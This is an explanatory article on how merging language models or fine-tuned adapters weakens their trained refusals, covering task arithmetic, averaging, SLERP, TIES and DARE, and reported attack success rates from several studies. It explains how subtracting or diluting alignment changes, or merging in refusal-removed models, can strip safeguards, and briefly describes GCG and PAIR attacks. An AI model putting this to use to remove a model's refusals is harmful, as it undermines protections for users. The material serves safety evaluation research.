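# Loss of safety alignment when models or fine-tuned adapters are merged

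## How models are merged and how their safety is tested

Model merging builds a language model from the weights of other language models, without further training. Developers usually fine-tune a model (continue its training on a smaller, specialised dataset) for one skill at a time, then merge several of the resulting sets of weights by adding or averaging them. The method is popular and takes little compute, but merged models are known to sometimes answer harmful requests that a parent model refused.

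That refusal comes from training. A *pretrained model* has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, and nothing in that objective discourages it from continuing a request for malware with malware. Developers therefore train it further, mostly by instruction tuning (training on pairs of instructions and good responses) and by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which updates the model based on people's preferences between answers. The resulting *aligned model* follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. "Alignment" has wider meanings elsewhere in AI research, but in the literature on merging it mostly means this trained tendency to refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, pointed out that developers had designed these techniques to restrain a model in use, not to withstand later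 changes to its weights.

People merge models because the alternatives take more computation. Someone who wants an aligned model that is also good at mathematics and medicine can train it on both, which takes data and computing time, or run several specialist models and pool their outputs, which multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Merging takes only a few arithmetic operations per weight, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than one of the originals. Song and Zheng (2026) report in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards and that toolkits such as MergeKit let people merge models without much algorithmic expertise. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *When Skills Meet Safety* that public model hubs host tens of thousands of merges. Merging requires access to the weights, so nearly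 all the evidence about its safety comes from open-weight models of up to about 14 billion parameters. It is unclear whether this evidence applies to much larger models.

### Adding and averaging weights

The usual ingredients of a merge are *experts*, models fine-tuned for one skill. An expert's *lineage* is the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) from which its fine-tuning started, and this may be a pretrained model or an aligned one. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the *task vector*: subtract, number by number, the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it, and what remains is the list of changes that fine-tuning made. Any model of the same architecture can receive those changes by addition. With several experts the general formula is

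θ_merged = θ_ref + Σ λ_i τ_i, where τ_i = θ_i − θ_ref.

Here θ_ref is the reference model's weights, θ_i is expert i's weights, and λ_i is the *merge coefficient*, which scales expert i's task vector before the addition.

Papers differ on which model they subtract from the expert to get a task vector. Ilharco and colleagues and *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) subtract the pretrained model, whereas Ma and colleagues subtract the aligned one. This choice affects safety. If the expert was fine-tuned from the aligned model, subtracting the aligned model leaves only what the skill training changed. If it was fine-tuned from the pretrained model, the result also includes the negative of the entire change made by alignment training, so adding that vector to the aligned model at full strength removes the alignment.

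Suppose an aligned model has only two weights, (2.0, 1.0), and is fine-tuned separately into a mathematics expert with weights (2.6, 1.2) and a medical expert with weights (1.8, 1.8). Subtracting the aligned model's weights from each expert's gives their task vectors, (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.8).

Weight averaging takes the mean of the two experts, (2.2, 1.5). Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) called the result a soup in *Model soups* and tested it on image classifiers. They fine-tuned CLIP, a vision model, 72 times with different training settings. A uniform soup of all 72 models scored 79.97% on the ImageNet recognition test, slightly below the best single model at 80.38%. A greedy soup, which tries the models one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall, scored 81.03%. Neither method tests for refusals, so a greedy soup of chat models selected for mathematical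 accuracy would keep a model that answers every harmful request if adding it did not lower that accuracy.

Averaging works at all only because the ingredients share an ancestor. Two networks that learn from scratch arrange their internal units in unrelated orders, and the mean of their weights is usually useless. Fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint keep the same order and stay close together. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the average of two models:

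f(θ_avg) ≤ ½[f(θ₁) + f(θ₂)] + (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where f is the error that training tries to reduce and L limits how sharply its slope can change. The last term shrinks as the two models get closer, which is the usual reason for optimism about merging. For safety the first term deserves more attention. Suppose f measures how far a model is from refusing harmful requests. The ceiling is then roughly the *mean* of the two parents, and the bound gives no assurance that the merge will refuse as reliably as the safer one.

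Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the reference instead. In the toy model, setting both coefficients to 1 gives (2.4, 2.0), while setting both to 0.5 gives (2.2, 1.5), the same result as the soup. Averaging k experts with a common reference is task arithmetic with every λ set to 1/k. Averaging therefore dilutes each skill, while full-strength addition preserves each change in full but may move the model further from its reference. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding pairs of image-classification vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. This was early evidence that a safety-related behaviour can be added and subtracted much as a skill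 can. Two common variants edit the task vectors before adding them. TIES trims small changes and resolves sign conflicts, while DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest.

Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc, so that the weight vector does not shorten. If Ω is the angle between the two, the halfway point is (θ₁ + θ₂)·sin(Ω/2)/sin Ω. The toy experts are about 20 degrees apart, and SLERP gives (2.23, 1.52) where the straight average gives (2.20, 1.50). In real merges the angle can be so small that the two methods give almost the same result. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small aligned model from Google. In every layer the fine-tuned weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99987 to the original, an angle of less than one degree,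 and MergeKit uses linear interpolation when the similarity is above 0.9995. The linear merge refused 81.1% of adversarial prompts and the SLERP merge refused 81.2%.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by keeping the original weight matrix W frozen and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then runs with W + s·BA, where s is a fixed scale. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank of 32, at which an update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The stored pair is a *LoRA adapter*. Its product s·BA is a task vector with the frozen model as its reference, and a user can add it to the weights permanently or load it only when needed. *Stacking* means loading several adapters onto one model at once, usually with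 every coefficient at 1.

### Counting refusals

To test how a merge has affected refusal, researchers give the model a list of harmful requests. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of requests that the model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. Some papers instead report the share of safe outputs. A *static test* sends each request to the model once, as written, without any attack, even though the metric is called attack success rate. Ma and colleagues use 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection. Qi and colleagues wrote their own 330, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.

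Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so a second language model, the judge, usually labels them, and the score depends partly on how it does so. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s in their headline rate. Ma and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed, HarmBench's own and Meta's Llama Guard 3. On 100 answers that they labelled themselves, this rule matched the human verdict 84% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). The HarmBench classifier alone had a higher kappa, 0.78, while Llama Guard alone had 0.42 and produced ASRs 10 to 40 points higher. ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Comparisons within a paper, with the same judge and the same requests, are much more reliable.

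In an *adaptive test*, an attacker searches for wording that defeats the particular model. The GCG attack uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply when appended to the request, while PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Static and adaptive tests can give different results even for unmerged models. Ma and colleagues ran GCG on 50 requests against two unmerged aligned models. The attack raised compliance from 24% to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only from 20% to 22% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although the two had performed similarly in the static test. The sample is small, and the 95% intervals for the attacked models (35–61% and 13–35%) just touch, but a second attack, built from public jailbreak templates, ranked merges of the two models in the same order. These figures are lower bounds, since an attacker with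 more computing time might do better.

A low ASR may also mean that the model no longer works, because ASR counts harmful answers, and a model that refuses everything or produces gibberish gives none. In an extreme case, Ilharco and colleagues compared subtraction on GPT-2 with a cruder method that trained the model directly away from toxic text. The cruder method cut toxic outputs to 0.0%, lower than subtraction did, but raised perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) from 16.4 to more than ten billion, meaning the model had stopped producing language. Careful studies therefore report a capability score with each ASR, often from MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and Ma and colleagues propose comparing safety only between merges of similar capability.

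A model can score well on capability tests and still refuse harmless requests. ASR does not measure this *over-refusal* either, so testing for it takes a separate set of harmless requests, preferably ones that resemble harmful ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on adversarial prompts. Its ASR on disguised harmful requests fell from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, but its refusal rate rose from 20–22% to 74–84% on harmless requests written in the same disguised style, and from 4.5% to about a third on plain harmless requests.

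### What fine-tuning does before any merge

A merged model's attack success rate (ASR) can reflect safety lost before the merge as well as during it. Fine-tuning can weaken an expert model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by fine-tuning two aligned models on ordinary instruction-following datasets such as Alpaca. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models in 2026.

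| Study | Model | Harmless training on Alpaca | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | one pass, all weights | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | one pass, OpenAI's service | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
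| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |

Later work supports the 2023 finding, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the training settings. Guo and colleagues trained for five passes, in small batches and at a higher learning rate than Qi and colleagues used on Llama-2. Qi and colleagues had found that smaller batches and higher learning rates generally make the erosion worse. The model behind the 75.4% result also lost general ability, with its MMLU score falling from 68.6% to 55.0%. That result is probably closer to the worst a developer would see than to a typical case. LoRA did far less damage at 100 examples, but at 5,000 its protection mostly failed on Llama while largely holding on Qwen.

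Fine-tuning on narrower skills can also weaken refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K alone, a harmless set of math problems, did so substantially in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. People use math models of this kind in merges.

The lost refusals seem to be overridden more than erased. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate of models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples back to 0%.

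The other change comes from the merge itself, and it can go in either direction. For a single expert the accounts are simple:

ASR(merge) − ASR(aligned) = [ASR(expert) − ASR(aligned)] + [ASR(merge) − ASR(expert)]

The change in safety between an aligned model and a merged one has two parts, the erosion caused by fine-tuning and the effect of merging. Adding one expert's task vector to its own reference model at λ = 1 reproduces that expert exactly, so merging has no effect. At λ = 0.5 the weights move halfway back towards the aligned model, which may restore some refusals. Combining several experts can produce weights that no training run ever reached, so testing each expert alone does not establish how the merged model will behave. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to report results for the aligned model, each expert alone and the merged model, all scored by the same judge.

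Choudhary and colleagues did this for their Gemma merges and found that merging brought refusals back. The aligned model refused 28.7% of adversarial prompts. A version fine-tuned to grade the harmfulness of medical requests refused 0.8%, and a sibling trained to refuse jailbreaks refused 88.0%. Averaging the two models gave the 81.1% already mentioned, close to the stricter parent and far above the original. The 0.8% does not show how often the grading model gave harmful answers, because the test counted only refusals. A model that replies to a dangerous request with a harm grade has not refused, but its reply may not be harmful.

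## Merging an aligned model with a less aligned one

Choudhary and colleagues averaged two Gemma models that both came from the same aligned model, so the average kept all the weight changes from alignment training. But developers often fine-tune an expert directly from a pretrained model, and averaging such an expert with an aligned model scales down the changes from alignment training.

### How averaging dilutes safety training

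Let θ_P be the weights of a pretrained model and s the changes that alignment training made to them. The aligned model's weights are then θ_P + s. An expert that a developer trained from the same pretrained model has weights θ_P + t, where t is the changes that the skill training made. Moving a fraction λ of the way from the aligned model to the expert gives

(1 − λ)(θ_P + s) + λ(θ_P + t) = θ_P + (1 − λ)s + λt.

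At λ = 0.5, the merge keeps half of s and half of t. If only one of K models is aligned, averaging them equally keeps 1/K of s, or about 14% with seven models.

The result is different if the developer trained the expert from the aligned model. The expert's weights are then θ_P + s + u, where u is the changes from skill training, and the same calculation gives

(1 − λ)(θ_P + s) + λ(θ_P + s + u) = θ_P + s + λu.

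The merged model keeps all of s for any value of λ. It may still refuse less than the aligned model, because u itself can weaken refusals, as the Alpaca training did in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so s captures more than safety. An expert may learn some refusals from its own training data, so t may contain part of s. If t contains a fraction a of s, the merge keeps (1 − λ + λa) of s.

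Task arithmetic with several experts can do worse than dilute. Suppose a developer uses the aligned model as the reference and adds experts that came from the pretrained model. Each task vector is then t_i − s, and the merge is

θ_P + (1 − Σλ_i)s + Σλ_i t_i.

Adding two experts' task vectors with coefficients of 0.5 leaves none of s, and adding them at full strength leaves −s. For example, if refusal depended on a single weight that is 0 in the pretrained model and 1 in the aligned one, and neither expert's training changed it, each task vector would have −1 at that position. Adding both at full strength would put the weight at −1, further from the aligned value than it is in the pretrained model. A weighted average cannot push the weight below 0, because its coefficients are positive and sum to 1.

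This describes the weights but does not show how refusals change. A model could keep refusing until most of s is gone, or it could stop after losing a tenth of it.

### Which checkpoint the experts came from

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, ran what they believe to be the first safety tests of merged models. They used two aligned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (below, Mistral and Llama), and three expert models: MAmmoTH2-7B for science and mathematics, WizardMath-7B-V1.1 for mathematics, and OpenBioLLM-8B for biology and medicine. Every merge used an aligned model as the reference. The paper does not discuss which models the experts were derived from, but most of this information is in the developers' documentation.

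In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained their expert from Mistral 7B on 10 million question-and-answer pairs they extracted from web pages. According to a note to their results, a model name without the suffix "-Instruct" refers to the released pretrained model. TIGER-Lab's model card for *MAmmoTH2 7B Plus*, whose table also covers the plain MAmmoTH2-7B, likewise lists the original Mistral as the starting point.

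WizardLM's *WizardMath 7B V1.1* (2023) gives its starting point as "Mistral-7B", without a suffix or version number. This is very probably the pretrained model, since the same page lists it at 37.8% on GSM8K, close to the 36.2% that Yue and colleagues list for the pretrained Mistral.

OpenBioLLM has the least clear documentation. One sentence in aaditya's model card, *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, names Meta-Llama-3-8B twice, and the second mention may have been meant to be a different name. But the parent model field lists only Meta-Llama-3-8B, the pretrained version. The developer trained OpenBioLLM with a rank-128 LoRA adapter on medical instructions and a public dataset of ranked answers.

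All three experts appear to have started from pretrained models, so merging any of them with an aligned model dilutes s. The formula fits the Llama case well because Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM share a pretrained parent. It fits the Mistral case less exactly. According to Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2*, that model comes from Mistral-7B-v0.2, which has a longer context window than v0.1 and a different setting for encoding word positions. If the experts came from v0.1, the merge also blends two slightly different pretrained models and dilutes the difference between them along with s.

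Mistral AI also describes its model as a quick demonstration without any moderation mechanisms. The model may therefore have received little deliberate safety training, although it gave safe answers to over 90% of harmful prompts in Hammoud and colleagues' test.

### How Hammoud and colleagues tested and tuned the merges

Hammoud and colleagues used a static test of 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails30K, a public dataset, and had Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, label each answer safe or unsafe. They reported the percentage of safe answers, so higher is better. They treat a safe answer as a refusal, but a classifier that looks for harmful content will also pass a vague or broken answer. MAmmoTH2, which was trained on web quizzes, still gave safe answers 64.8% of the time. Models with no particular safety training can therefore score in the sixties on this test, and the useful range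 of the scale is roughly 50 to 100.

The scores are fairly stable. Mistral scores 91.5%, 91.6% and 91.9% in three tables. With 1,733 prompts, sampling error is about two percentage points either way for a model scoring in the sixties.

Hammoud and colleagues combined the weights using SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES (DARE followed by TIES). All three methods require choosing coefficients, and the researchers compared several ways to do this.

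Grid search tries every combination of settings from a short list. For TIES with two models, it tried three coefficients (0.25, 0.5 and 1) with three settings for how much of the task vector to keep, which made nine merges. The reported merge was the one with the highest accuracy in the expert's field, so safety was not a factor in the choice.

EvoMM, which Takuya Akiba and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the fixed list with an evolutionary search. It draws several sets of coefficients at random, builds a merged model from each, and scores every merge on a chosen criterion. It then draws new coefficients close to the best set and repeats. Each round builds 4 + ⌊3·log(n)⌋ merges, where n is how many numbers the search tunes, so tuning three numbers takes seven merges per round. One search took about 45 minutes on four A100 GPUs.

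LM-Cocktail, from Shitao Xiao and colleagues in 2023, is cheaper because it never tests a merged model. It scores each ingredient separately on a few example questions using cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer. The coefficients are then

λ_t = softmax(w_t), where w_t is minus the average cross-entropy of model t.

The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, so every ingredient contributes to the merge, however badly it does. If one ingredient has an average cross-entropy of 1.0 and another has 1.5, their coefficients are 0.62 and 0.38.

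Both methods tune for whatever data they receive. If that data consists of biology questions, refusals count for nothing. Hammoud and colleagues' remedy was to treat refusal as one more skill and include examples of it. An uncensored model, Dolphin-2.9-Llama3-8B, wrote harmful questions. Every model in the pool answered them, Llama Guard 2 picked out the refusals, and the researchers kept one refusal at random for each question, discarding any question that no model refused. For the domain data, each expert wrote questions in its own field and answered them itself. Each set had 1,000 examples. EvoMM then searched for coefficients that maximise

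L_merge = L_safety + αL_expert,

where each L is minus the merged model's average cross-entropy on one dataset and α, set to 0.3, weights the domain questions. For LM-Cocktail they simply pooled the two datasets. One weakness is that Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals and scored the final models, so any blind spot in the classifier affects both.

### What the two-model merges did

Each cell below shows the share of safe answers, then accuracy in the expert's field, both in percent. "Accuracy only" means the search used only the domain questions.

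| Merge | Choice of coefficients | Mistral + MAmmoTH2 | Llama + OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone | – | 91.5 / 49.6 | 97.9 / 68.9 |
| Expert alone | – | 64.8 / 53.1 | 48.3 / 71.8 |
| TIES | grid search | 72.7 / 53.7 | 89.3 / 74.1 |
| TIES | EvoMM, accuracy only | 61.6 / 52.0 | 79.8 / 73.2 |
| TIES | EvoMM with safety data | 78.1 / 54.2 | 96.0 / 73.6 |
| DARE-TIES | grid search | 72.9 / 53.3 | 89.3 / 74.1 |
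| DARE-TIES | EvoMM, accuracy only | 60.6 / 51.7 | 80.1 / 73.8 |
| DARE-TIES | EvoMM with safety data | 78.3 / 54.0 | 96.1 / 73.8 |
| SLERP | grid search | 75.1 / 53.7 | 82.3 / 74.1 |
| SLERP | EvoMM, accuracy only | 71.9 / 52.9 | 86.0 / 74.2 |
| SLERP | EvoMM with safety data | 77.6 / 54.0 | 90.7 / 74.2 |
| LM-Cocktail | accuracy only | 72.5 / 53.3 | 92.6 / 74.1 |
| LM-Cocktail | with safety data | 74.4 / 53.2 | 94.1 / 74.0 |

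Every merge is less safe than its aligned parent. The Mistral merge made with TIES and grid search scored 4.1 points higher than Mistral on accuracy and 18.8 points lower on safety. Adding safety data improved on grid search in every EvoMM and LM-Cocktail comparison where grid search was available, and it lowered accuracy by at most half a point.

The two pairs behaved very differently, though. Mistral and MAmmoTH2 have a mean safety score of 78.2%, and none of the eleven merges scored meaningfully higher, even with safety data. Llama and OpenBioLLM have a mean of 73.1%, and all eleven merges exceeded it, most by more than ten points. The Llama merges were much safer than the Mistral ones even though OpenBioLLM was the least safe model in the study, which seems at odds with the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch".

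The Llama merges might be safe because the search gave OpenBioLLM a small coefficient, or because Llama's refusals survive dilution better than Mistral's. Several Llama merges were more accurate than either parent, so OpenBioLLM contributed something. Hammoud and colleagues do not report the coefficients that the searches chose, so it is hard to say why these merges are safe, and the table is not a direct test of the dilution formula.

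LM-Cocktail's scores changed by only 1.9 and 1.5 points when it received safety data, as its design would suggest. It compares only the ingredient models' average scores, and the softmax turns modest differences between them into modest changes in the coefficients. EvoMM builds merged models and checks whether they refuse, so it can find a combination that works even when the ingredients' separate scores would not predict it.

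### How much of the loss came from the tuning data

In the Mistral pair, the accuracy-only EvoMM merges were less accurate than the grid-search merges with every merging method, and they were also less safe. The search had apparently settled on coefficients that were poor for both, so these merges may not be evidence that tuning for accuracy destroys safety.

In one ablation (a repeat experiment that changes one setting), Hammoud and colleagues reran the TIES merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM with real questions from the benchmarks' validation sets instead of questions the experts had generated. The accuracy-only merge rose from 79.8% safe to 89.7%, about the same as grid search, while the merge with safety data barely changed, from 96.0% to 96.2%. Adding safety data therefore improved safety by 16.2 points with generated questions and 6.5 with real ones. It helped in both cases, but more than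 half of the larger gain reflects bad tuning data rather than a conflict between skill and safety.

The other ablations used the same pair. Two of them varied the weight on the domain questions and the number of examples:

| Setting | Value | Safe answers (%) | Biomedical accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on domain questions, α | 0.3 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| | 1 | 88.9 | 73.4 |
| Examples in each dataset | 200 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
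| | 500 | 93.0 | 73.8 |
| | 1,000 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

Raising α to 1 lowered safety by seven points without improving accuracy. Results varied little for α up to 0.5, and accuracy stayed high even at α = 0, when the search used no domain questions. That is a little surprising, since a search that optimises only for refusals could return a model close to plain Llama, which has 68.9% accuracy. The dip in safety at 500 examples has no obvious explanation. A third ablation varied the number of search steps, normally 100. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that more steps favour safety over accuracy, since at 200 steps the merged model gave safe answers 97.3% of the time but its accuracy fell to 72.2%. At 300 steps, however, safety fell back to 96.3% and accuracy rose to 72.8%, and a search of only 50 steps did about as well as one of 100. Differences of two or three points between these runs probably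 reflect the randomness of the search.

### Merges that fall below their worst ingredient

Some of these merges scored below both parents, although diluting s should leave a merge somewhere between them. In the Mistral and MAmmoTH2 pair, the accuracy-only TIES and DARE-TIES merges scored 61.6% and 60.6%, against 64.8% for MAmmoTH2. That gap is small, but it was large when Hammoud and colleagues merged three models, which on their own scored 91.6% (Mistral), 80.0% (WizardMath) and 65.0% (MAmmoTH2).

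| Merge of Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH2 | Grid search | Accuracy only | With safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |
| DARE-TIES | 72.8 | 48.3 | 81.1 |
| LM-Cocktail | – | 62.3 | 65.3 |

The accuracy-only TIES merge was 49.1% safe, almost 16 points below the least safe model used in it. It also scored slightly lower than MAmmoTH2 alone on ARC, a set of school science questions (56.2% against 57.2%).

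The formula for task arithmetic with several experts offers a possible explanation. WizardMath and MAmmoTH2 both appear to come from a pretrained model, and Mistral was the reference, so each task vector subtracts some of s. Coefficients that sum to more than 1 would have removed all of s and then moved the merged model further in the opposite direction. Merging only two models cannot do this unless the single coefficient is above 1. The explanation is unproven, since the coefficients are unknown and TIES alters the task vectors before adding them. Prompt formats may matter too. Hammoud and colleagues say that their method needs every ingredient to use the same chat template (the fixed layout that marks the user's and the model's turns), and WizardLM asks users to strictly follow a prompt layout that differs from Mistral's.

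LM-Cocktail's accuracy-only merge also scored below MAmmoTH2, at 62.3% against 65.0%. Overshooting cannot explain this, because LM-Cocktail's coefficients are positive and sum to 1. However, the 2.7-point gap is not much larger than the test's sampling error.

Hammoud and colleagues found the same thing in *mistral-megamerge-dare-7b*, a public model built from seven others with DARE and downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. Three of those seven scored between 91.9% and 93.0%, one scored 79.2%, and the other three scored about 62%. The merge scored 53.0%, nearly nine points below the worst of the seven and 24.5 points below their average. It was also not consistently better than the seven models at anything else.

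Every pool that Hammoud and colleagues tested contained a poorly aligned model: MAmmoTH2 at about 65%, OpenBioLLM at 48.3%, or the three public models at about 62%. The experiments show that a merged model can inherit the poor alignment of its least safe source model and can end up even less aligned. They do not show that merging only safe models produces an unsafe one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), a paper about attacks that use merging, makes the stronger claim that a merged model can answer requests both source models would refuse, which needs separate evidence.

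### Interpolating between a pretrained model and its aligned version

An experiment without an expert avoids most of these complications. If t is zero, the merge is θ_P + λs, where λ is now the fraction of s that the merge keeps, and any change in behaviour comes only from diluting s.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, ran this experiment to repair calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Alignment training had made every model they tested overconfident, and moving part of the way back to the pretrained weights partly corrected this. For Gemma-3-12B, going back about halfway also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to about 44%, compared with 42.4% for the pretrained model and 39.8% for the aligned one.

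They tested safety at nine points along the line for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. ToxiGen measures toxicity, and higher scores are safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, and higher scores mean the model knows more. The table shows some of the nine points and Gemma's scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Fraction of s kept (λ) | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Gemma IFEval | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP |
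|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (aligned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

In this experiment, the toxicity score fell much faster than s, while instruction following declined slowly. When s was reduced by a tenth, Gemma lost 28.2 of the 43.2 points it had gained from alignment training, and at half of s it had lost almost all of them. Qwen lost its whole gain at the first step. Gemma's instruction following was less than one point lower at λ = 0.9, so a slightly diluted model followed instructions nearly as well as the aligned one but was much less safe. The halfway merges that were best for accuracy had no measurable safety benefit left.

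One reason to be cautious about this is that neither test measures how often the model refuses harmful requests. The drop of 25 to 28 points between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9 in two unrelated models, followed by a long flat stretch in one of them, is also suspiciously abrupt. Toxicity training may be fragile, or the aligned models and the merges may have been tested differently. A measurement at λ = 0.95 would help to tell which. Finally, the Llama merges in Hammoud and colleagues' study kept most of their safety while gaining skill from an expert, which would be odd if the first tenth of s always mattered this much.

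A developer cannot build extra alignment into a model before merging it simply by scaling up s. When Hu and colleagues tried λ above 1, performance collapsed, with IFEval falling from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2.

### Whether the pretrained model sets a floor

Hu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model is a "Safety Floor", meaning that any merge between it and its aligned version must be at least as safe as the pretrained model. The pretrained weights are already public, so in their view such a merge adds no new risk.

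Their own measurements do not support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the pretrained Qwen on ToxiGen, between 57.8% and 59.3% against 60.3%. On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, all nine Gemma merges scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than the pretrained Gemma, and six of the nine Qwen merges also scored higher than the pretrained Qwen. These differences are small, and Hu and colleagues give no error ranges, so some may be noise. But the WMDP result is what one would expect from their main finding, because if merging makes a model better at answering difficult questions, it will probably also make it better at answering hazardous ones.

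Nothing guarantees that every model on the straight line between two models is at least as safe as the worse of the two. Song and Zheng's bound limits a merged model's error to the average of its parents' errors plus a term that grows with the distance between them, and this term can easily be larger than the gap between the parents. In Hammoud and colleagues' study, some merges were less safe than their worst parent, in one case by almost 17 points. Those merges combined several expert models and mostly used TIES or DARE-TIES, so they do not show that plain interpolation between two versions of one model can have the same effect. They do show that mixing something safer into a model can make it less safe.

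The argument about new risk has a different problem, which is that a pretrained model follows instructions poorly. The pretrained Gemma followed only 19.4% of IFEval's instructions, while the λ = 0.9 merge followed 76.2%, so the merge would be more useful to someone who wants help with something harmful. For a company that offers a merged model to the public, the relevant comparison is in any case the aligned model its customers would otherwise have used. Hu and colleagues are more careful in their ethics section than in the argument about the floor. They warn that merging back towards a pretrained model could weaken refusals, and say that anyone who does it should test the result thoroughly for safety.

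## Merging harmless skills into an aligned model

Hammoud and colleagues' merges included poorly aligned models, which a developer can avoid by fine-tuning experts from the aligned model itself. The merged model then keeps all of s, the change from alignment training, at any coefficient, and only u, the change from skill training, can weaken its refusals. How much a harmless u weakens them varies greatly with the aligned model, the skill and the test requests.

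### A grid of 120 merges

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, to measure this under fixed conditions. They used three aligned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (below, Qwen, Llama and Mistral), and merged two ingredients into each model separately. The harmless one was a mathematics skill, which they trained as a rank-16 LoRA adapter with one pass over MetaMathQA, a public set of maths problems. The other was a refusal-removed model, a public version of the aligned model with its refusals taken out. With four merging methods and five coefficients, this makes 120 merges. Half of them contain only the maths skill, and the other 60 show the effect of deliberately removing refusals on the same scale.

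Each merged model answered the 400 HarmBench requests once, and an answer counted as harmful only if both judges flagged it. The table gives the static ASR, in percent, of the merges made with task arithmetic.

| Aligned model | Ingredient | Unmerged | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | maths skill | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen | refusal-removed model | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
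| Llama | maths skill | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama | refusal-removed model | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral | maths skill | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Mistral | refusal-removed model | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

The other three methods (linear interpolation, TIES and DARE-TIES) gave similar results, with all four ASRs within 3.5 points of one another for any given model, ingredient and coefficient. Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the task vector, not the merging algorithm.

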